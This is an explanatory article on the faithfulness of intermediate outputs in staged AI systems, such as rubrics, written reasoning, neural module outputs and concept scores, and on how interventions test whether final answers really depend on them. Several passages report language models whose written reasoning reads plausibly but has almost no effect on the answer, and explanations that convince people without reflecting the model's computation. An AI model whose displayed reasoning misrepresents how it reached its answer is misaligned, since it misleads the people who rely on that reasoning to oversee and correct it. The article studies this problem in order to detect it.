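# Faithfulness of Intermediate Representations in Multi-Module AI Systems

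## What it means for an output to use an intermediate

Many AI systems work in stages and produce a readable intermediate result before the final output. A medical system fills in a checklist before it recommends a referral, a driving system marks pedestrians before it brakes, and a chatbot writes out its reasoning before it replies. People inspect these intermediate results to understand a system, catch its errors, and sometimes correct it by hand. These uses assume that the final output depends on the intermediate result, meaning that the output would have been different if the intermediate result had been different. Research on the faithfulness of intermediate representations tests that assumption.

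Four kinds of system will serve as examples. A concept bottleneck model classifies an image by predicting scores for named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's beak, and then predicting the species from those scores. A neural module network turns a question or statement into a small program and runs each step with a learned module. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) gives a program for the sentence "All the dogs are black" that finds the dogs in an image, selects the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. Large language models often produce checklists. In one task from *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), a model grades a student's chemistry answer by filling in a rubric of six to eight true-or-false items and then writing a score. Finally, in a driving stack, a perception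 module turns camera images into a list of what is on the road, and a planner picks the manoeuvre.

X is the input, M is the intermediate output and Y is the final output. In the chemistry task, X is the student's answer, M is the completed rubric and Y is the score.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. The field still relies on this distinction.

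A system can easily produce plausible explanations that are not faithful. For example, a developer could add a component to a classifier that writes a sentence justifying each decision, and train that component on justifications written by people. The sentences will sound human because the training rewards that, but nothing makes them reflect the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case because it has legal consequences.

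People's ratings of an explanation can't establish whether it is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need an explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, even though the highlights are random. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), accordingly defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is, whether or not it is faithful.

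A readable intermediate in a staged system can easily be mistaken for a built-in explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to a network's processing of the others, were once considered inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They propose degrees of faithfulness instead, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers measure it through proxies that rest on different assumptions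 and give different results across tasks and models.

### Three separate claims

Someone who says that a system "refers patients on the basis of the checklist" is making three claims at once.

1. *Meaning.* M has the meaning that its label gives it. If the item "fever" is ticked, the patient has a fever.
2. *Dependence.* Y depends on M. Change M while the input stays the same, and Y changes in the way that M's meaning implies.
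3. *Exclusivity.* Y depends on X only through M. Once M is fixed, changing the input makes no further difference.

To say that an output *uses* an intermediate is to assert dependence, and only that. A faithful intermediate needs meaning as well.

The claim about meaning can be false even when the other two claims are true. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified driving system that predicts yes-or-no concepts from a dashcam image, including "red light" and "pedestrian", and feeds them to a fixed rule that stops the car if either is present. The system learns only from correct driving decisions. Because the rule treats the two concepts alike, the system can learn to predict "red light" for pedestrians too and still make every decision correctly. The decisions depend on the concepts and nothing else, since the rule has no other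 input. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation can wrongly include a red light.

The error becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose the designers add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. If a pedestrian is there, the system classifies them as "red light", so the "pedestrian" concept stays off and the car drives on. The error also weakens formal verification, because a proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is on gives little assurance if that variable does not track pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, where a system gets its labels right, in line with the rules, but assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts.

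*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives an even simpler case, in which the task is to say whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. A model can achieve perfect accuracy by recognising the digits and adding them, or by mapping every odd digit to 1 and every even digit to 0.

An output can also depend on an intermediate without depending on it alone, and this seems to be usual for language models. Somov and colleagues edited rubrics, fact-checking answers, table queries and code traces across 12 models and 4 benchmarks. The edits often changed the final answer, but not reliably to the one that the edited intermediate implied. They call such intermediates "influential context rather than stable causal mediators", where a mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect.

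Separating these claims also resolves an apparent conflict about human labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using them to evaluate faithfulness, because labels bias the evaluation towards what a model *should* have done. Subramanian and colleagues measure "module-wise faithfulness" by comparing each module's output with human annotations. Both positions are reasonable, because annotations are the obvious way to check whether the output of a "find dogs" module corresponds to dogs, but they cannot show whether anything downstream depended on that output.

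### Setting the intermediate by hand

Establishing that Y depends on M takes an experiment, because both come from X. For a very ill patient, the system will produce a checklist full of yeses and also a referral, so the two will agree even if no part of the system counted the yeses.

The notation for the experiment comes from the study of causation. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), do(M = m\*) means setting M to m\* from outside, as a controlled trial assigns a treatment instead of waiting to see who takes it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines this for a computer program as replacing the mechanism that normally computes M with a constant and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. This differs from selecting past cases in which M happened to equal m\*, because those cases had different inputs, which may have caused the output.

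The effect of an edit from m to m\* is then

P(Y | X, do(M = m\*)) − P(Y | X, do(M = m))

The input X is the same in both terms. If a system refers a patient with probability 0.9 when its own checklist is in place and 0.2 when the edited one is, the effect on "refer" is −0.7. For a system without randomness, the effect on any answer can only be −1, 0 or 1. The do() in the second term is a useful control, even though m is what the system produced anyway. Pasting text into a language model's context can disturb the model whatever the text contains, and pasting the original back in the same way cancels that disturbance.

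When an intermediate is edited, the answer must change to the one the edited intermediate implies, not just to a different one. Somov and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which a fixed rule computes the decision from the intermediate, so that every edit has exactly one correct decision.

A hypothetical clinic uses a checklist with three yes/no items (persistent fever, unexplained weight loss, abnormal blood count) and refers a patient if at least two are yes. System A fills in the checklist and decides by counting the yes answers. System B fills in the same checklist but decides directly from the doctor's notes, and its decisions happen to match the checklist rule in 95 of 100 cases. A reviewer would find the decisions in either system's records almost perfectly consistent with the checklists.

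We can now edit all 100 lists to reverse the decision each one implies. A list of yes, yes, no becomes yes, no, no, while a list of three yeses needs two answers changed.

| Out of 100 patients | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matches the original list | 100 | 95 |
| Decision changes after the edit | 100 | 0 |
| Decision matches the edited list | 100 | 5 |

System A's decision changes to match every edited list, while System B's never changes but still matches the edited list for five patients. In those five cases, B's decision had disagreed with the original list. Because there are only two possible decisions, reversing the list made it agree with B's unchanged answer. The 5 per cent match rate is therefore not evidence that B partly uses the list. If B had agreed with the original lists in only 70 cases, it would have matched 30 edited lists without using any of them. Anyone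 who reports how often answers match edited intermediates should also report how often the answers changed.

The table does not measure whether the items mean what their labels say. Suppose the first stage of System A swaps two items, ticking "weight loss" for fever and "fever" for weight loss. The number of yeses stays the same, so A still scores 100 in every row.

### Holding the intermediate fixed

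Testing exclusivity requires the reverse experiment, which keeps one patient's checklist but pairs it with another patient's notes. System A's decision still follows the checklist, while System B's follows the notes.

This measures the direct effect of X on Y, which is the sensitivity of Y to X while everything between them stays fixed. Pearl illustrates this effect with hiring discrimination, where a court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The *controlled* direct effect of changing the input from x\* to x, with the intermediate M set to a chosen value m, is the average of Y under do(X = x, M = m) minus its average under do(X = x\*, M = m).

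The direct effect can depend on m, the value at which the intermediate is held. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving a certain drug, which works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero, but it does if aspirin is held at a normal dose. Similarly, a clinic system might refer everyone with three yeses on the checklist but consult the notes for everyone else. An experimenter who fixed the checklist at three yeses and swapped the notes would see no change and might conclude that the notes don't matter. Exclusivity therefore requires a direct effect of zero at *every* value of the intermediate.

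Pearl also defines a *natural* direct effect, which holds M at the value it would have taken under the original input rather than at a value the experimenter chooses. For the aspirin patient that value is zero, so the natural direct effect is also zero. This effect is hard to estimate in medicine because it requires observing the same person both treated and untreated. Software avoids this difficulty because one can run a program twice from the same starting point.

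The matching *indirect* effect is the change in Y when the input stays the same but M is replaced with the value another input would have produced. When this equals the total effect of changing the input, Geiger and colleagues call it complete mediation. A diagram of the system then has an arrow from X to M and one from M to Y, but none directly from X to Y.

There is a stronger condition still. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", set out to define when a network's internal activations contain a simplified model of whatever produced its data. They split the network into two parts. The first turns the input into hidden activations Z, and the second, f₂, turns Z into the output. A simple function g reads the model M off the activations. M is *causally complete* if there is a function φ such that

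φ(g(Z)) = f₂(Z)

In words, a person who had only M could work out the network's output without seeing the activations or the input.

For a labelled intermediate, this requirement is stricter than complete mediation, because the architecture alone can guarantee mediation. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that the final output of a concept bottleneck model depends on the input only through the predicted concepts. But the "red beak" score is a number such as 0.83, and the paper also points out that these numbers can encode more than the probability that the beak is red. If the second step uses that extra information, the raw scores still contain everything the output depends on, but nobody could predict the output from what the labels mean.

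Li and colleagues do not expect to find complete world models in models like ChatGPT. They suggest that one might exist in small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic). A weaker condition requires only that M determine some aspect of the output. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which earlier researchers had found a single neuron that tracked sentiment. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made the text positive. The neuron controls the tone without determining the next character.

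They also advise checking the equation on activations that ordinary inputs never produce. This advice suits the clinic because, on ordinary inputs, System B looks almost the same as a system that counts its checklist. We can tell the two apart only by using checklists that don't match the notes.

### Four kinds of bypass

A bypass is any route by which information from the input reaches the output without passing through the intermediate's stated meaning.

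The most common bypass in language models arises because the input stays available. When a model writes its score, the student's answer is still in the context next to the rubric, and the score can come from either. System B is a pure case of this. Writing the intermediate in another medium does not remove the bypass. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, and its causal model treats the output as a function of both the reasoning steps and the original problem.

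Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tried to measure how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They ran language models with and without a reasoning text, copied hidden activations from the run without it into the positions of the reasoning words, and recorded how far the probability of a reference answer fell. They compared this with the fall when they copied the same amount into other, randomly chosen positions, and turned the difference into a score from 0 to 1 for each layer. The average score was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, and 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B. They use the term "bypass regimes" for the near-zero cases, where the text reads well but has almost no measured effect.

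Such scores can miss reasoning text that mattered. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge, a model may take in the text at an early layer and store the result at other positions, so that later copying has no effect. Their summary also gives phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B identical values in every column, which looks like a transcription error. It would be unwise to rely much on small differences between models.

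In another kind of bypass, called leakage, the intermediate itself carries more information than its label describes. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), concept-based models often encode additional input information into their concepts during training because it raises accuracy on the final task. A "red beak" score might settle at 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another whose beak is just as red. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) formally defines leakage about the task as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another), Ĉ is the predicted concept, C is the true concept, and Y is in this case the correct label. In the example, the score is more informative about the species than the beak's real colour would be. An edit test can miss leakage because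 switching "red beak" off may well change the predicted species, which makes the dependence look intact even though the model relied heavily on the difference between 0.91 and 0.94.

In a modular system, a later module can also do an earlier one's job. In a program that finds dogs, keeps the black ones and counts them, the counting module is supposed to work from the selection it receives. Subramanian and colleagues point out that if it also receives the image's visual features, it can learn to find and filter the dogs itself, and the selection may then be wrong without harming the count. An earlier module can also do a later one's job. In their opening example, a basic network correctly answers that not all the dogs are black even though its "find" module has missed one of them, because finding and filtering have merged into one step. They also test a module that extracts an answer directly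 from a passage of text. A program consisting only of that module has no intermediate steps to inspect.

Finally, the displayed intermediate may sit on a side branch that does not feed into the final stage. Li and colleagues describe an abstract case in which one part of the hidden activations contains a perfectly good world model, but the rest of the network takes its input only from the other part. A driving system could easily have this structure. Suppose one network processes the camera images, a decoder turns its features into outlines of pedestrians on the dashboard screen, and the planner takes the same features directly. Even if the outlines were excellent, erasing one would not change the car's path, because the planner does not receive them. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the component that writes justifications after the fact is also a side branch.

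### Why training on the answer does not help

Training a system to make good decisions may not teach it to rely on a checklist, even if the checklist contains what the decision requires. The usual training signal only compares Y with the correct answer, so two systems that give the same answers receive the same score, whether or not they used the checklist.

In a common design for systems that combine learned concepts with fixed rules, reviewed by Marconato and colleagues, the probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of all the concept assignments consistent with it under the rules, and training raises that sum. Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits (1 to 9) and the correct label is 10. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) lists the nine assignments that fit, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). Putting all the probability on the right assignment gives the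 same training score as putting it all on one of the wrong ones. Such shortcuts are optima of the training objective, so standard gradient-based training, which improves a model through small steps that raise the score, cannot correct them.

More data removes some of these errors, because a misreading that gives the right answer for one sum will often give a wrong answer for another. Marconato and colleagues list training set coverage among the conditions that matter, along with the rules, the family of networks and the loss function. But if a rule treats pedestrians and red lights identically, a network can't learn to tell them apart from dashcam images with correct stop-or-go labels, however many it sees.

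Training on the final answer doesn't penalize these bypasses either. A language model can score the student's essay directly and ignore the rubric without penalty, provided the score is right. Such training can even reward leakage, because when the named concepts are too few to determine the label, any extra information that leaks through reduces the error. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* makes the corresponding point about models with a side channel around the concepts, where forcing the final step to rely on the bottleneck alone can considerably reduce accuracy. In a module network, a correct final count provides very little feedback about what the "find" and "filter" modules should each have selected, so a flexible counting module can take over their steps. Subramanian and colleagues found that modules trained on final answers failed to perform their intended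 steps even when the researchers supplied the correct programs. The final answer provides no training signal for a decoder on a side branch.

Measuring accuracy on fresh data from the same source will not reveal the problem, because accuracy also depends only on the answers. Training the intermediate on its own labels improves its meaning, and is how the dashboard outlines would become good in the first place, but the planner would still take its input from somewhere else.

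## Checking that each module does what its label says

Researchers can check the claim about meaning without intervention, by deciding what each stage should output on a set of inputs and comparing that with its actual output. Subramanian and colleagues turned this into a systematic procedure in 2020. They gave the network the correct program so that a misread sentence would not count against the modules. Annotators marked the right output for every module, and the researchers scored each type of module separately. The researchers also calculated the highest score a module could reach, since it can only choose from the options it is given.

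### How the network runs a program

The network's parser writes the program and its executor runs it. For "All the dogs are black," the program is `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`. Before any module runs, an object detector proposes 36 boxes per photograph, and a transformer called LXMERT turns every box and every word into a vector.

The module `find[dogs]` takes the vector for "dogs" and gives each box a probability of containing a dog. `filter[black]` takes those probabilities and the vector for "black", and should leave a high probability only on the black dogs. `count` turns the result into a number, and `equal` compares that number with the count of all the dogs. The lists of probabilities are the intermediate outputs, which anyone can draw as boxes on the photograph.

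The sentences came from NLVR2, a dataset in which a model receives two photographs and a sentence and must classify the sentence as true or false. Crowd workers had already broken the sentences into steps, and the researchers converted those steps into programs automatically. A few of the programs treated as correct are clumsy, including one that searches for the same brown dog twice. Experts drew the correct bounding boxes for every module in 536 examples.

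### Scoring the boxes

The detector's boxes rarely match hand-drawn boxes exactly, so the researchers counted two boxes as aligned if their overlap was more than half of the total area they covered together. A module selects a box when it gives that box a probability above 0.5. *Precision* is the share of selected boxes that align with a drawn box, *recall* is the share of drawn boxes that align with a selected box, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two.

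Suppose a photograph shows three dogs and `find[dogs]` selects four boxes: two around the first dog, one around the second and one around a chair. Three of the four boxes contain a dog, so precision is 0.75. The module found two of the three dogs, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.71.

The networks answered about equally well, but their modules differed a great deal:

| Network | Correct answers (%) | Module F1 |
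|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counting with a small graph method | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Graph method, words without context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Graph method, pretrained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Graph method with both | 68.7 | 0.47 |
| Best attainable | – | 0.89 |

LXMERT alone, without modules, answered 71.7% of the questions correctly, and the network with the worst modules nearly matched it. The ceiling is 0.89 rather than 1 because the detector sometimes proposes no box that fits the drawn one. The best network reached only about half of that ceiling.

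The 0.11 would be higher under some other ways of averaging. The table gives the mean of the F1 scores of single examples, which can fall far below both mean precision and mean recall. Those were 0.39 each for the flexible counter. (If one example has perfect precision and no recall, and another has the reverse, mean precision and mean recall are both 0.5, but mean F1 is zero.) When Subramanian and colleagues averaged over single uses of a module instead, the flexible counter's network scored 0.39 and the best one 0.55, with a ceiling of 0.92. Those two networks ranked in the same order under every method they tried, so the finding holds, but comparing an F1 from this paper with one from another paper is unreliable without checking how each was averaged.

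The average also does not show which words the modules have learned. In one of the networks, `find` scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, and 0.05 for safety pins. Someone who inspected only a few photographs of dogs would greatly overestimate how well the module works.

### Why the modules went wrong, and what helped

The flexible counting module can do the other modules' work. It multiplies the boxes' visual features by their probabilities, sums the results and passes the sum through a small neural network. In one example, `find` gave most of the boxes meaningless probabilities, but the counting module still produced the correct count of three.

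The simplest remedy is a counter that only adds up the probabilities, so training on a wrong count directly corrects `find` and `filter`. But it counts poorly, because twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one dog, and two overlapping boxes around the same dog count twice. The graph method learns to ignore low-probability and overlapping boxes, using fewer than 300 parameters and still without access to the visual features. With this method, accuracy recovered a little and F1 stayed at 0.28.

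Training the modules directly on correct outputs helped more. The researchers pretrained `find` and `filter` on simple questions from another dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?", for which they could work out the correct boxes. This raised F1 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy.

The third remedy is to blank out the other words in the sentence before computing the vector for a module's word. Otherwise, a transformer mixes the meaning of neighbouring words into each word's vector, so the vector for "car" in "red car" may already include the redness. `find[car]` can then select only the red cars, leaving nothing for `filter[red]` to remove. In one example, `find[llamas]` selected no llamas at all, presumably because the sentence was about llamas *eating* and these were not. Blanking out the other words fixed that case. On its own, this remedy lowered accuracy by about two points, but combined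 with pretraining it gave the best modules.

The gains were uneven. The score for `find` rose from 0.12 with the flexible counter to 0.52 in the best network, but the score for `relocate`, which moves from an object to one of its parts (such as from a dog to its tongue), fell from 0.27 to 0.21. It is hard to tell whether `relocate` got better or worse, because its targets are small and difficult to draw boxes around, and its score rose under a different averaging method.

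### The same test on text

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the exercise on DROP, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, many of which call for counting, sorting or arithmetic. Here a module outputs a probability for each word of the passage. If the program contains `find[touchdown run]`, the probability should fall on the phrases that describe touchdown runs. Annotators marked the right phrases for 215 questions, and the score for a module is

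I = −Σᵢ log(total probability on the words of phrase i)

A lower score is better. Suppose a passage contains two touchdown runs and the module puts 0.4 of its probability on one and 0.1 on the other. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.92 + 2.30 = 3.22. The best possible split, half on each, gives 1.39, so a perfect module scores zero only when there is a single phrase to find. The paper doesn't report a best achievable score for DROP comparable to the 0.89 for images.

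Training with labels for some module outputs lowered the average from 11.2 to 6.5, while the F1 score of the final answers went from 65.3 to 65.7. The labels came from rules of thumb and covered only the modules that find numbers and dates. Other modules also improved, with `find` going from 13.7 to 7.6.

The text network could also include a catch-all module, `extract-answer`, which takes the answer straight from the passage and helps with questions that the other modules can't express. But whenever the parser chooses it, the other modules get no training, and the underlying language model learns to do the reasoning internally. Removing it improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8, the paper's clearest case of readable steps reducing performance.

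One result doesn't fit the paper's description of it. The researchers also removed the modules for sorting and comparing, on the theory that `find` would then have to pick out the longest touchdown by itself. They write that faithfulness got significantly worse, at 8.4 (lower is better). But the comparable network with those modules, trained without output labels, scored 11.2, so faithfulness improved when they were removed. The 8.4 is worse only than the 6.5 scored by the network trained with the extra labels. The theory may still be right, since `find` misses a touchdown after the change in one of their examples, but the 8.4 score isn't evidence for it.

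### Do better modules generalise better?

The researchers also tested whether modules that do what their labels say generalize better, since a `find` module that really finds dogs should still find them in longer or unfamiliar programs. On NLVR2, the better modules showed no advantage in three such tests, including one with programs longer than any in training, and the network with the worst modules tended to do best. On DROP, the researchers trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than". Training with labels for the module outputs raised answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3.

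The second result is large, but the network with labels also received information that the other network did not, so its advantage may come from knowing how to find numbers rather than from faithfulness. Rahman et al. (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, are optimistic about newer models. Their measure also tests whether behaviour changes when the visual evidence changes, which module F1 does not, so their claim and the NLVR2 result concern slightly different properties.

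The main limit of module scoring is that it doesn't measure whether a module's outputs influence the answer, and correct outputs may have no influence. Even if `find` and `filter` were trained to the F1 ceiling of 0.89, the flexible counter could still locate the objects itself. With the counter that only adds, the count must depend on the modules' probabilities, but we know this from reading the code, and it would be true even if F1 were zero.

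### Concepts that are used and wrongly named

Neuro-symbolic models, which apply fixed rules to learned concepts, can fail in the opposite way. In a reasoning shortcut, the label depends entirely on the concepts, but the concepts have the wrong names, as in the case where a model identified pedestrians as red lights.

The smallest example uses two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Now let the network read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

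| True digits | Correct label | Inverted reading | Label from inverted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A model that inverts the digits in this task gets every label right while getting every digit wrong. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a model on the task 20 times. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 had the digits inverted, about what a coin toss would give.

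Scoring the predicted digits against annotations reveals the error in any of those 11 models, but editing the digits does not, because flipping one digit still flips the label as the rule requires.

If the label were the sum of the two digits instead, the inverted reading would turn 0 + 0 into 2, and training would rule it out. So the danger depends on the rule, and one can measure it before training anything. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, count the ways of misreading the concepts that fit all the labels. Write g for the true concepts, β for the rule and α for a consistent way of translating true concepts into predicted ones. The number of translations that training cannot tell apart is the number of α for which

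β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Of the translations that give the right labels, one is the correct reading and the rest are shortcuts. In the XOR task, a network that reads each image separately, with the same weights, has four possible translations: leave the digits alone, swap 0 and 1, call everything 0, or call everything 1. The last two fail because they always give the label 0, so swapping is the only shortcut. A network that reads both images together can turn each of the four pairs into either of the two pairs with the same label, which makes 2⁴ = 16 translations, 15 of them shortcuts.

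The number of possible translations grows quickly. The 2023 paper uses three bits, and the label is whether the number of ones is odd. Each of the eight combinations shares its label with three others, so an unrestricted network could learn any of 4⁸ = 65,536 translations. The researchers trained 30 accurate models with each of three neuro-symbolic methods, on data that covered every combination. All 90 models learned a shortcut, but none did when the researchers forced them to process each bit separately.

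That remedy worked so well partly because the number of bits, three, is odd. If one network reads every bit, its only plausible error is to invert them all, which changes the label when there are three bits but not when there are two or four. On a four-bit version, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports a concept accuracy of 50% for every model and interprets this as a sign that training favors neither the correct reading nor the inverted one.

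Gaps in the training data allow further shortcuts. In one experiment from the 2023 paper, the models learned to add two digits from 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Depending on the method, their F1 score was 85% to 99% for the sums but at most 0.3% for the digits. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, one method scored 71.4% for the actions and 39.4% for the concepts. Adding labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%.

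Other remedies add information to the training signal. A model trained to predict both the sum and the product of two digits reached a concept F1 of 99.8%, compared with zero when it was trained on the sum alone. A few labels can also help considerably. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) raised concept F1 from 4% to 96% on the restricted addition task with one labelled example per concept. But of the ten kinds of remedy that Marconato and colleagues list in their review of the field, none has yet been shown to prevent every shortcut on the driving data.

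One can train several models without any annotations and compare the concepts they learn. If the models disagree, as van Krieken's runs did when they split 11 to 9, the labels don't determine what the concepts mean. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the models may have learned the same shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) avoids training and treats the question as a logic problem, looking for symmetries in the rules that would allow two concepts to be swapped.

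A model could also represent uncertainty about which reading is right, but most neuro-symbolic models can't do this properly because they predict each concept independently. To represent uncertainty about the XOR digits, such a model would have to give each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1. All four pairs would then be equally likely, and the label would be a guess. Van Krieken and colleagues show that a model that predicts the pair jointly can assign 0.5 to (0, 1) and 0.5 to (1, 0), which keeps the label certain while the digits remain uncertain.

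### Programs written by language models

Neural module networks trained from scratch are now rarely used. From 2023 on, language models began writing the programs. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes how VisProg uses GPT-3 to turn an instruction into a short program that calls ready-made vision models, and how ViperGPT does the same in ordinary Python.

Ready-made modules aren't trained on the final answer, so a counter can't learn to do the work of `find`. This removes one cause of the problem that Subramanian and colleagues found, but the modules can still be wrong. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) examined 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets by hand and traced most of the errors to the vision models and very few to the programs. In one example, the question was whether a picture contained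 a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program was correct, but the module that checked whether the laptop was plastic gave "no" a score of 0.69, which made the final answer wrong.

Even a flawless program is weak evidence that its modules do what their labels say. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code about images, distinguishes three checks: whether the answer is correct, whether the code runs, and whether its operations follow an expected pattern. It warns that a valid program can still pass irrelevant evidence through plausible steps.

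Recent work scores the steps, though less strictly than work in 2020 did. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) runs each program, collects the value that every block of code produces, and uses those values to label the steps. Hand-written test cases check the logical operations, and code that fails to compile counts against the step. Because no one has to draw boxes, this method scales to many more than 536 examples. However, a block can run without errors and still return the wrong object.

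Reasoning written in prose can't be run like a program. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) splits the text into steps that describe the image and steps that draw inferences, then asks a vision-language model whether each description is true of the image. The paper reports that the model's judgments correlate highly with human ones. This is encouraging, although a judge of the same kind as the model under test may well miss the same visual details.

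*CodeV* (2025) comes closest to the old module score. It evaluates models that write code to crop a large image before answering, and GPT-4o judges whether each crop shows the object in the question. An example counts as faithful if *any* of its crops shows the object, and the score is the share of correctly answered examples that are faithful. An example can therefore count as faithful even if the model makes nine irrelevant crops before the right one, or crops the right object every time but takes its answer from the full image.

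## Finding extra information inside concept scores

Concept bottleneck models can leak extra information through their scores for named concepts. They look safe from most kinds of bypass because their final step receives only those scores.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its modern form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They took an ordinary image classifier, resized one layer to have one neuron per concept, and added a training penalty for any neuron that did not match its concept. The network up to that layer is the concept predictor g, which turns an image x into scores ĉ = g(x). The rest is the label predictor f, which turns the scores into a label, ŷ = f(ĉ). People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new ones.

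One of their models graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues trained each model in three ways. In *independent* training, g learns to predict concepts from images while f learns to predict the label from the *true* concepts, and the two parts meet only when the model is in use. *Sequential* training teaches g in the same way, but f then learns from g's scores, mistakes included. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

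label error + λ × concept error

A small λ gives priority to the label, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary classifier.

| Training | X-ray error (root mean square) | Bird species wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The concept models graded x-rays about as well as the ordinary classifier. On birds, joint training closed most of the gap between the concept models and the ordinary classifier. Of the three training methods, only joint training lets errors in predicting the label change the concept scores.

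### How a correct score can carry the species

Suppose two species both have spotted wings and match on every other listed concept. A joint model scores "spotted wing" at 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other. Both scores mean "present", so the model's concept accuracy is perfect. But the label predictor can still separate the species with a cutoff at 0.94.

Training strongly favours this trick. The usual penalty for a concept is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is 0.094 for a score of 0.91 and 0.030 for a score of 0.97. Keeping one species at the lower score therefore adds 0.064 to the penalty. With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds only 0.0006 to the total loss. Without the difference in scores, the label predictor could do no better than chance between the two species, which would add a loss of 0.69 per photograph,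 about a thousand times as much.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* shows the same effect in trained models. The task had two yes-or-no concepts, and the label was "yes" if either was present. With λ = 1, the scores for one concept already varied with the label and the other concept. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the label's than like that of the concept they were supposed to represent.

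The same paper explains why this matters in medicine. A model might recommend cancer treatment based on concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, when the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the tumour-grade score also encodes hints that the cancer has spread, a clinician who corrects the grade will unknowingly overwrite those hints too.

### A bottleneck of one concept

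Two papers exposed the problem in 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a model restricted to a single x-ray concept should do badly, since one concept carries little information about the overall grade. They trained a model on each of the ten concepts alone and compared it with an "oracle" that received the concept's true value.

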